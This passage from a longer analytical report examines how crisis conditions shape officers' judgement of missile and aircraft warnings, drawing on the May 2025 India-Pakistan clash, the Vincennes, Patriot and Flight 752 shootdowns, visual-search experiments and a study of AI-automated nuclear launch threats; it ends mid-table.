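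The next conflict began after gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025. India blamed Pakistan and struck targets there on 7 May. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reports that this was the first time India had used cruise missiles, including the BrahMos, on Pakistan, and the first time Pakistan had used conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles on India. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) also describes the missiles on both sides as conventionally armed.

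The crisis peaked on the night of 9 to 10 May. At about 1:45 a.m., Pakistan's military spokesman claimed India had fired six missiles, all of which had fallen on Indian territory. The Stimson Center found no evidence for the claim. It suggests Pakistan either wanted an excuse for firing its own missiles or had real signs of an Indian attack and misread them. If the second explanation is right, Pakistani officers raised a false alarm less than an hour before a real strike.

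At about 2:30 a.m. India hit Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's capital. The base shares a military compound with the Strategic Plans Division, which handles nuclear planning and whose offices are more than a kilometre away. Christopher Clary, a political scientist at the University at Albany, said in a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld that the strike may have seemed more dangerous to Pakistan than India intended. A rumour that India had also hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills has very little support, and the Indian Air Force denied it.

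A few hours later, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which is responsible for nuclear decisions, according to The Daily Star's *Pakistan PM calls meeting of body that oversees nuclear arsenal*. Within about three hours, Defence Minister Khawaja Asif said no meeting had taken place and none was scheduled, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Pakistan minister denies nuclear body meeting after offensive launched on India* (2025). The announcement may have been a signal to India and the United States, and the denial may have been meant to leave time for diplomacy.

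It is uncertain whether this was a nuclear crisis in the strict sense, because there is no public proof that either country raised the readiness of its nuclear forces. American officials received "alarming intelligence" on 9 May, before the announcement about the command authority, but have not revealed what it was.

### Thirty to forty-five seconds

In July 2025 Rana Sanaullah, a politician and former interior minister who advises Pakistan's prime minister, said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos missile fired at Nur Khan might carry a nuclear warhead. NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* and The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025) reported the remark, which The Week took from a video on social media. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, an essay on shrinking decision times,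 treats the figure as unverified.

At Mach 2.8 in the thin air at high altitude, a BrahMos covers about 0.85 km a second, so a missile 100 km away would arrive in about 118 seconds. The table compares such flight times with how long American officers needed for similar steps in 1979 and 1980.

| Distance left when officers see the missile | Time to impact | Steps that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 38 km | 30 to 45 seconds | Reporting a fast object and its direction |
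| 100 km | 2 minutes | Sending an alert; SAC ordered crews to their aircraft two minutes after its first false display in June 1980 |
| 300 km, the older estimate of the missile's range | 6 minutes | Comparing reports with other command posts; the conference in November 1979 took almost six minutes |
| 500 km, its reported extended range | 10 minutes | The same, followed by a very short briefing for a leader |

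Sanaullah's figure is therefore possible if Pakistani officers recognised the threat only when the missile was within about 40 km. In 2022 they had tracked a missile for almost seven minutes. The fighting may have shortened the warning. India had attacked Pakistani air-defence radars on the two previous days, and the Stimson Center thinks Pakistani operators may also have reduced their radar emissions to avoid weapons that home in on them. The missile also arrived among drones and decoys. Conflict can therefore degrade officers' sensor evidence while making them more likely to assume the worst.

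Pakistan had to decide on a nuclear response within the 45 seconds only if it planned to launch before impact. If it waited, it would learn from the explosion which kind of warhead the missile had carried. Waiting was riskier because the target, Nur Khan, was near planning offices that a nuclear warhead could have destroyed. Indian media, citing Indian intelligence, reported that Pakistan feared further attacks on its command system after the strikes, but this has not been publicly confirmed.

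### What a track cannot show

A dual-capable missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Many Indian media reports call the BrahMos dual-capable, but the US Air Force's intelligence centre lists it as conventional, and the Federation of American Scientists knows of no public evidence that it can carry a nuclear weapon. CISS's *Crisis by Confusion* argues that its payload of 200 to 300 kg would be enough for a compact warhead. A large enough payload would make a nuclear BrahMos technically possible, but does not show that India has built one.

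The doubt can still matter, because officers have to act on what they believe the missile might be. India would have faced the same problem with Pakistani missiles. *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (Tasleem, 2026) argues that Pakistan had to plan its response knowing that India might mistake a conventional missile for the start of a nuclear attack, but gives no example of Indian officers making that mistake. Pakistan has tested an air-launched cruise missile, the Ra'ad, that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, but *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen and Korda, 2025) found no evidence that it was in service as of July 2025.

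A crisis makes a nuclear attack more likely, but it can also give officers reason to think an incoming missile is conventional. Many conventional missiles were fired in May 2025, and by the time of the Nur Khan strike, India had apparently already used the BrahMos against Pakistan without a nuclear warhead. Officers therefore had good reason to expect the same again. An unexplained missile near a nuclear command site might have been harder to judge at the start of a confrontation, before either side had fired anything.

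Pakistan's different responses in 2022 and 2025 are weak evidence that tension changes how officers interpret a track. Pakistan took no military action over the single missile in 2022, but it answered the 2025 strikes with its own. Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar said the attack on Nur Khan had left "no option but to retaliate". However, the 2022 missile was unarmed and launched by accident, while the 2025 strikes were deliberate and destructive, so Pakistan had reason to respond differently however its officers interpreted the tracks. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons even when Indian missiles struck close to its nuclear planners.

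### Hotlines, launch notices and computers

A military hotline helped end the fighting, but it was too slow to have helped identify a missile in flight. By India's timeline, Pakistan's director-general of military operations first called his counterpart at 9:15 a.m. on 10 May. The two men did not speak until 1:15 p.m., and they agreed on a ceasefire at 3:30 p.m. *Stability Under Pressure* (Akhtar, 2026) gives American diplomacy most of the credit for arranging the ceasefire. One Indian journalist also reported a short call at 10:38 a.m. about Pakistani fears of an attack on the port of Karachi. If the report is accurate, Pakistan used the line to ask about a strike it expected, which is probably the best use of a hotline before a launch.

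In the 2022 accident, India could have called Pakistan while the missile was in flight only if someone had been ready to make the call. Advance notice would not have helped, because it covers only planned launches, such as the Norwegian one. In wartime, governments have little reason to announce their launches or to trust an enemy's announcement.

Automation could save some time. The Stimson Center describes India's air and missile defences as an integrated system, and reports speculation that Pakistan had linked its ground and airborne sensors more closely with its fighters. Such links pass tracks along faster, but these accounts do not show whether computers or officers classified each track. With 30 to 45 seconds left, an officer would have almost no time to check a computer's classification.

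## When air-defence crews fired: Vincennes, Patriot and Flight 752

No nuclear false alarm has ended in a launch, and *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports no known case of an accidental war. The closest evidence on how officers come to fire at a nonexistent threat is from conventional air defence. American crews did so over the Persian Gulf in 1988 and in the Iraq war of 2003, as did an Iranian crew near Tehran in 2020.

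### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing about 290 people. The best account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Its chief investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

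The crew of the Vincennes had reason to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit another American ship, USS Stark, in May 1987, and new instructions then stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. Intelligence had warned of an Iranian operation over the 4 July weekend. Iran had also just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared.

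The Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for four minutes when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late. Times in the table are GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | Distance | Ship's recorded data | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, sending a civilian code | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, civilian code only | The identification supervisor reported a military code that Iranian F-14s used |
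| 06:51 | 28 | About 7,000 feet | The ship told the task force commander that it would fire at 20 miles; an officer called out that it might be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, held his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 to 14 | 11,230 feet, then 12,000 | A sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet | The ship fired two missiles, which hit at 13,500 feet |

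The airliner climbed throughout. The Vincennes's tapes show this, and crew members aboard a second American ship, USS Sides, also recalled seeing it climb.

The military code was probably genuine but came from another aircraft. The supervisor had pointed his code reader at the area around Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Fogarty concluded that the reader could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day let radio signals travel unusually far.

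The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts the data to fit what he expects. The sailor who made most of the reports was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. Fogarty also thought the sailor might have confused altitude with range, which really was falling.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a different explanation. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and the computer had reassigned 4474 to a distant US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Fogarty's timeline partly supports this, as it puts track 4474 at 448 knots, 110 miles from the ship. The Vincennes later reported its target's speed as 445 knots, although the airliner had been flying at about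 380. But Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of track numbers on the data link between the ships, and one wrong answer would not easily account for repeated reports of a descent.

If the track number did contribute, it is too simple to say that frightened people overrode a correct machine. Still, the correct altitude was available on the consoles. Rogers was watching large displays that could not show altitude, so he relied on his air-defence adviser, who had the figure on his own screen but did not check it. The adviser told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

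The Vincennes crew's error was almost the opposite of automation bias. Fogarty found that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that the system could not identify types of aircraft. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, nevertheless repeats the common claim that Aegis misidentified the airliner and that the crew trusted it too much to object. Kania's criticism of the user interface is better supported, since the code reader and the displays both made mistakes easier.

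### Who had to prove what

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. He believed Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats "until proved otherwise". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, he told reporters that the captain never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight.

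Crowe meant this as a defence of Rogers, but it also shows how hard it was for an airliner to look harmless. The airliner was flying in a civilian air corridor, sending a civilian code and giving off no radar signals that would identify a fighter, but an attacker might hide in the corridor, a military aircraft could send the same code, and an F-14 could fly with its radar off. Even a climbing aircraft could have attacked the ship.

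These points are all true, but weak evidence still has some value. Suppose an attacking F-14 had a 50% chance each of climbing, staying in the corridor and sending a civilian code, while an airliner would almost always do all three. If the signs are independent, seeing all three cuts the odds of an attack to about an eighth of what they were. Dismissing each sign as inconclusive loses that information.

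The Vincennes crew sent several warnings on military and international distress frequencies, and counted the lack of an answer against the aircraft. Fogarty thought that the pilot was probably too busy during the climb to listen to the distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

Recent experience may also have misled the Vincennes crew. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. These challenges underrepresented civilian traffic because ships challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious. Controllers in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July.

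USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft and offers a rough comparison. Its captain judged the contact to be no threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship, gave off no suspicious signals and would have been poorly armed against ships if it was an F-14. The Naval History and Heritage Command writes that he correctly took it for an airliner but did not say so, because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture.

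The Sides had the same intelligence warnings as the Vincennes, but it was not in the gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards it. The two ships' different readings of the aircraft are therefore some evidence that immediate danger changed how people interpreted it, although the captains also differed in temperament and training.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The American Patriot system did make the kind of error that people often attribute to Aegis. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents in March and April 2003, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reported that the system had misidentified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile,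 a weapon that homes in on radars. The board's full report is classified, and the public summary gives no minute-by-minute sequence of events.

The batteries' job was to defend against ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Patriot has an automatic and a semi-automatic mode. An Army psychologist who worked on it recalled for the think tank CNAS (2017) that it was one of the first American weapons able to use lethal force with little direct human oversight. The Board found that crews in Iraq operated the system largely automatically and that the Army had trained them to trust the software.

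In a heavy missile attack, Patriot crews would have to rely on automation because they would have no time to examine each track. But in 30 days the batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With 60 Patriot units operating, the system had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate could kill someone.

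Two safeguards should have caught the errors. One was an electronic system by which friendly aircraft identify themselves. The Board said it "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises. The other was information from other radars and command posts, but the data links were inadequate and a battery could be "very much alone".

According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, 18% of Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, which matches two out of 11. On those figures, a crew that fired whenever the computer reported a missile would have been right nine times out of 11. That may explain why trusting the computer seemed reasonable, but the figures leave out any false reports that crews rejected, so the computer's record may have been worse.

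It is also unclear whether tension made these crews trust their systems more, since we can't compare them with the same crews in peacetime. They had been instructed and trained to expect an attack before any aircraft appeared on a screen.

In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked a friendly American fighter. The false reading led the pilot to believe that an enemy missile battery was targeting him, and he attacked the radar.

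The Board recommended more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training. About ten years later the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, still judged the training inadequate for complex engagements.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 8 January 2020

In the Iranian case, a machine gave a faulty reading and a person decided to act on it. The United States had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani five days earlier, and Iran had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq during the night. DW reported that Iran's air defences were on high alert for retaliation. According to World of Aviation, they went to a higher alert level at about 04:00 local time, and the military took over clearing departing flights.

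The military cleared Flight 752 at 06:10, and the Boeing 737 left Tehran's main airport two minutes later, bound for Kyiv. About five minutes after take-off, an air-defence unit of the Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at it, 30 seconds apart, killing all 176 people aboard.

Iran's investigators said the crew that shot down Flight 752 had failed to realign its radar after the unit's recent move. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) gives the error as 107 degrees, while the final report put it at 105. According to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020), the operator saw an object on an unexpected path and notified his command. The message did not get through, and he fired without receiving a reply, although his procedures required approval. Iran also said that he could have recognised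 an airliner even with the radar misaligned.

A Canadian forensic team checked this account in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). It calculated that the error would have made the aircraft seem to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq, instead of the south-east. An operator waiting for American retaliation would have found that direction alarming.

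The team doubted that misalignment alone could explain the shootdown. The unit had probably been operating for six hours, long enough for the crew or its commanders to notice the error. The Government of Canada's report also concludes that the unit had very likely consulted its command about earlier departures from the same airport. If the radar was already misaligned, those flights would have appeared in the wrong place too, yet the unit let them pass. So something else must have been different for Flight 752, and the failed message is the most obvious candidate.

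A military coordination centre had civilian radar and flight data that could have saved Flight 752, but Iran gave no evidence that the data had reached the unit that fired, according to the Government of Canada. Iran had an interest in blaming one operator, because a failure by his superiors would raise wider questions about the decision to keep the airspace open. Canada had lost many citizens and had its own reasons to press Iran, but its criticism that Iran's explanation is incomplete seems fair.

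Iran's final report did acknowledge a wider cause, the danger that the military alert itself posed to civilian aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Mistaken Identity* quotes the report as saying that safety measures had failed against "the threats caused by the alertness of defense forces".

### Which reading prevailed

The source of the hostile reading differed from case to case.

| Case | What indicated an attack | What could have shown the aircraft to be harmless |
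|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Crew reports of a descending F-14 | Altitude and civilian code on the ship's own consoles; the judgement aboard USS Sides |
| Patriot | The computer's classification of aircraft as missiles | Electronic identification; data from other air-defence systems |
| Flight 752 | An operator's judgement of a misaligned radar picture | The military clearance; civilian radar and flight data |

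All three cases suggest that crews under threat favour whichever reading indicates an attack, whether a person or a machine produced it. Simple deference to machines would not explain why the Vincennes fired, and the Patriot crews should have been harder to convince if a crisis simply made people trust their own judgement.

These cases cannot prove that claim by themselves, because a mistaken shootdown happens only when the crew has judged the aircraft hostile. Crews that looked again under threat and held their fire leave much less of a record. Rogers himself let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had said he would fire, and the Iranian unit seems not to have fired on earlier flights. How people handled the evidence supports the claim more strongly. The Vincennes crew treated an unidentified aircraft as an enemy by default, counted its silence against it, and did not accept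 its civilian behaviour as enough to clear it. The Iranian operator did not treat the lack of a reply as a reason to wait.

NORAD's reported crisis practices had a similar bias, because only positive indications counted and a sensor outage could be treated as one. The shootdowns make it more believable that officers would apply the kind of rules Blair described, but they do not show that NORAD's officers ever did.

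### What carries over to nuclear weapons

The largest difference from a nuclear launch is how much harm a mistake would do. Rogers thought he might lose his ship and its crew if he waited, and he knew that a mistaken shot would destroy one aircraft. A nuclear launch may require far more certainty than would justify that shot.

The Iranian operator was also physically able to fire without the approval he was supposed to obtain, whereas a frightened officer at a nuclear-warning radar could pass on a false alarm but could not launch anything.

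All three shootdowns also took place during fighting or a few hours after it. They are a better guide to nuclear alarms during a conventional war, such as the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, than to alarms during a standoff in which nobody has fired.

Extra levels of command give less protection than they seem to if each relies on the one below for its information. The captain of the Vincennes consulted a superior, who agreed that the ship could fire if the aircraft ignored a warning. But the superior had no usable live data link and could not check the identification, so his agreement added no evidence that the aircraft was hostile. A president who is told that NORAD has high confidence that an attack is under way could be in the same position. Podvig's argument that Petrov's superiors would have caught the false alarm in 1983 is stronger because they had their own radar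 data.

The time pressure can also be similar. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. A president who relied on one kind of sensor might have roughly as long in a submarine attack. He would not be commanding a gunfight at the same time, as Rogers was, but he would have had far less practice.

Horowitz and colleagues warn that people might surrender their judgement to an automated system in a nuclear crisis. The Patriot cases make that a reasonable worry, but people had plenty of control aboard the Vincennes and still made the wrong decision. Crowe recommended that the ship's large displays show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. In a nuclear command post, the person who decides should likewise be able to see the sensor data alongside officers' conclusions from it.

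## Experiments and war games with human participants

The crews that shot down airliners and friendly fighters were under several pressures at once. Experimenters can change one pressure while holding the others steady, which makes its effect on people's judgement easier to see. But experiments are less realistic, because most participants are volunteers looking at pictures on a screen, and nothing happens to them if they are wrong.

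### When targets become common

An officer watching for missiles in calm times is looking for something that almost never appears. Airport screeners and radiologists also look for rare targets, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reviews the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe's work on why they miss them. Only three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease, whereas laboratory studies of visual search usually put a target in half of the images. Psychologists call the share of images that contain a target the target's prevalence.

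Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a similar experiment with 141 people. When targets appeared in 50% of the images instead of 10%, the hit rate (after subtracting false alarms) rose from 40% to 58%. But false alarms also rose, from 0.4% to 2% of the images without a target.

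In *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) simulated a baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. According to their summary, which the security writer Schneier (2010) quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, participants raised more false alarms and took much longer to decide that a bag was safe. In another experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert raised and lowered the prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 images. Participants became more willing to report a target as targets became more common, and less willing as they became rarer.

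Moving from calm to crisis resembles a rise in prevalence. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, 0.004% of alarms were real in calm times and 29% in a crisis. If officers respond as the volunteers did, a crisis should make them less likely to dismiss a real attack and more likely to accept a false alarm. But most crises would not resemble the 98% experiment, because an alarm with a 29% chance of being real is still more likely to be false. That experiment is closer to the situation of an officer already convinced that war has come.

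Professionals show much the same pattern. Wolfe and colleagues gave radiologists 100 breast scans, half of which showed cancer. With the radiologists' consent, they later mixed the same scans into the hospital's normal workload over many months. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in their normal work, more than twice as many as in the test, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. This study is better evidence than the tool searches, because the radiologists were experts who believed that a patient's health might depend on each answer.

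### Sharper eyes or a lower standard of proof

People might find more targets because they pay closer attention, or because they need less evidence before they report something. Closer attention would help an officer in a crisis. Needing less evidence would help the officer recognize a real attack, but it would also make the officer more likely to believe a false alarm.

Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each image gives the viewer an impression of some strength, and that images with a target give stronger impressions on average. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how strong an impression must be before the viewer reports a target. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

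d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The example in the table has three viewers with equally good eyesight (d′ = 2) but different standards of proof.

| Viewer | Criterion (c) | Real targets reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Neutral | 0 | 84% | 16% |
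| Ready to report | −0.5 | 93% | 31% |

The viewer who is ready to report catches more targets than the reluctant one, but raises more than four times as many false alarms.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of rare targets (1% to 30% of images) with moderately common ones (40% to 60%). People demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, a very large shift in criterion of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, was only 0.13 standard deviations better with common targets, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

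The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported the biggest effects, which suggests that researchers may have left weaker results unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The direction of the shift is much more certain. Caruso and colleagues expect future studies to find a shift of between 0.1 and 3.5, always towards more reluctance when targets are rare. They did not look at very common targets, so the evidence that these markedly increase false alarms comes from far fewer experiments.

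Attention may still play a part. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that people's minds drift from a search when targets seldom appear. If that were the whole explanation, a crisis might help officers by keeping their minds on the screen. But mind wandering should also make people worse at telling targets from harmless images, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable sign of that. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes another cause, the habit of pressing the same key that people form when they keep giving the same answer. That part of the effect should matter little in a command post, where officers discuss each serious alarm.

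### How far the standard should move

People who lower their standard when targets become common are not necessarily making a mistake. Let p be the prevalence. A viewer who wants to make as few errors as possible, and regards all errors as equally bad, should set the criterion at:

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

With d′ = 2, the best criterion is 0 when half of the images contain a target and 1.1 when a tenth do. The participants in these experiments therefore moved their criterion in the direction that follows from Bayes' rule.

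If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, rather than equally bad, the best criterion rises by about 1.15 at every prevalence. That is slightly more than it rises when prevalence falls from 50% to 10%. As with the earlier launch threshold, weaker evidence can therefore justify a precaution, such as sending bomber crews to their aircraft, without justifying a launch.

Wolfe's volunteers faced no such difference in consequences, so their results provide little evidence about whether an officer would use one standard for a precaution and a much higher one for advice to launch. The results do show that people readily adjust to how often targets appear. Motivation may reduce the effect of rarity, as the title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* states. But rarity still affected the radiologists, who had strong reasons to care about being right.

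### Learning from experience and from instructions

Volunteers in experiments learn how common targets are by seeing them. No officer has ever seen a real nuclear attack on a warning screen, so a crisis changes what officers have been told to expect but not what they have experienced. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* points out that expectations from experience and from instructions can affect a search differently. This is a serious limitation of the experiments, which may overstate the effect of a crisis.

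*Prevalence-based decisions undermine visual search* (2013) describes an experiment that comes closer to an officer's position. People searching difficult images reported targets faster when targets were common, and their answers followed a similar pattern in a further experiment in which no targets appeared. The study concludes that such answers came partly from a decision about what was likely to be there, not purely from what people saw. An officer looking at an ambiguous track during a crisis could make the same kind of inference without noticing it.

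Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was almost one standard deviation larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right. They think a long run of confirmed "no" answers teaches people to keep saying no. Officers in a warning post get very clear feedback, because half an hour after each alarm no missile has hit. Years of calm should therefore make them reluctant to believe an alarm, like the Soviet operators who treated odd signals as malfunctions. A crisis would have to outweigh that experience, which may be one reason some officers doubt an alarm even when their leaders expect war.

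Without feedback, the effect can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted ambiguous items into categories. As one category became rarer, people counted more borderline cases as belonging to it. Lyu and colleagues later found that feedback reversed this, making people stricter. In searches for a target, leaving out feedback has usually weakened or removed the shift towards reluctance without reversing it.

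Radar crews and intelligence officers might therefore react differently to a long calm. Intelligence officers seldom learn whether an enemy was preparing an attack, since a quiet week could mean that the enemy called off its preparations. Like the people in Levari's experiments, they might begin to treat ordinary activity as suspicious when real threats become rare. If so, strategic warning could be oversensitive before a crisis begins, while radar crews are still inclined to dismiss what they see. None of these experiments tested intelligence officers, so this is only a plausible extension of the results.

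Drills could change the balance too. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of helping people find rare targets, and most failed. One method seemed to work: people practiced briefly with common targets and full feedback, then searched for rare targets without feedback. Some evidence suggests that this practice also helps airport screeners.

Warning crews get something similar when they train with simulated attacks. Such training could keep them from dismissing a real attack in calm times, but it might also make them more likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis, when they already think an attack is more likely. The benefit may wear off quickly in a post where every alarm outside training turns out to be harmless.

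### Deadlines

Wolfe and Van Wert's participants took much longer to say a bag was safe when nearly every bag contained a target. The same hesitation in a command post could use up the time officers need to dismiss an alarm. In Barrett and colleagues' timing model, officers take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve a detection, and 40% of apparent submarine attacks on the United States are still unresolved by the deadline for launching on evidence from one kind of sensor.

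If expecting an attack doubled the average time to resolve an alarm to seven minutes, the unresolved share would rise to 63% for submarine attacks and from 0.3% to nearly 6% for land-based ones. The doubling is only an illustration, because people screening bags decide alone and in seconds, whereas officers confer. But it shows how a crisis could make alarms more dangerous even if every officer kept the same standard of proof.

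Time pressure also leads people to give up accuracy for speed. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* reports this as a consistent result across many kinds of search, from letters and shapes to X-ray images. Some studies set a fixed deadline, such as three seconds, while others base it on how fast each participant worked without one.

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to decide whether an X-ray image of a bag showed a gun or a knife. Participants uncovered the image piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it they had looked at. For half of the experiment, a computer first displayed a red or green signal to indicate whether the bag contained a threat.

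People with ten seconds detected weapons better than people with five. When an image contained no weapon, those with five seconds also uncovered less of it before they answered. If someone didn't answer in time, this counted as "no threat", so the only error that running out of time could cause was a missed weapon.

In Barrett and colleagues' model of a crisis, by contrast, an unresolved detection counts as evidence of an attack. Time pressure could therefore lead a warning post either to miss a real attack or to report a false one, depending on its rule for unresolved alarms. Changing that rule might do more to prevent a mistaken launch than training officers to decide faster.

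### When people follow a machine

The computer in Rieger and colleagues' experiment was right 85% of the time, but participants did worse with it than without it. The researchers attribute this to the computer being only moderately reliable, so that it did not improve on what people could do alone. They cite earlier experiments by Rice and colleagues, which found that extreme time pressure makes people rely more on automated advice. This can improve people's results if the machine is more accurate than they are, but if it is less accurate, relying on it more would add to the harm the deadline already does.

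An 85% success rate can also be misleading when targets are rare. In every 60 bags, half of which contained a weapon, the computer raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon, so 29 of its 37 alarms (78%) were right. If only one bag in 1,000 had contained a weapon, a computer with the same error rates would have been right in about 0.4% of its alarms. Participants had good reason to trust the alarms in the laboratory, but it would be a mistake to trust them as much in a warning post, where real attacks are rare.

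According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, people depend less on automated advice as it becomes less reliable, but may still depend on it below a reliability of about 75%, when they would do better to ignore it. How much they depend on it also varies with how obvious its errors are. This may help explain why Soviet operators distrusted equipment they had often seen fail, although procedures probably mattered more to the American officers of June 1980.

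The concept of reliability is hard to apply to a nuclear warning system, though. The system is almost always right, because it correctly gives no alarm through thousands of hours without an attack, yet almost every serious alarm it raises is false. Officers who understand these facts could trust the system because of its whole record or distrust it because of its alarms. The laboratory studies give little guidance on which record people would have in mind during a crisis.

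Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) tested a computer that marked possible cancers on breast scans. People missed fewer cancers when the computer marked the right place. When it marked the wrong place, they missed more cancers and raised more false alarms than they did without help. People usually miss more targets when targets are rare, but the computer removed this effect when they were looking for a range of targets, which suggests that expectation does not always decide the outcome. An officer who receives a computer's alarm is in a similar position, so the alarm's accuracy may matter as much as how likely the officer thinks war is.

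None of these studies put participants through a real emergency. The deadlines made people hurry, but fear may affect attention and memory in ways that a countdown does not. The tasks also gave each person only one image and one piece of advice. Officers in a warning post can telephone a radar site and ask the crew what their radar shows, as American officers did in 1979 and 1980, and this may protect them from errors that a lone participant could not avoid.

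### Automated launch as a threat

In the studies described so far, a machine gave advice and a person decided. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, studied whether a nuclear threat is more believable when a government claims to have handed the launch decision to a machine. A leader who threatens nuclear war against a nuclear-armed enemy may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would bring retaliation. A computer programmed to launch would do so despite that risk.

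Participants in three experiments in the United Kingdom read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Two experiments involved members of the public and one involved Members of Parliament. In the basic version, President Putin warned NATO not to attack his forces with missiles or strike aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In the human-controlled version, the threat did not involve automation. In the automated version, artificial intelligence would launch the weapon if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed his orders.

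An explicit threat of either kind had a clear effect. In the first experiment, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. The table shows how much automation added to the effect of an explicit threat.

| Automated threat compared with human-controlled threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
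|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | About 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
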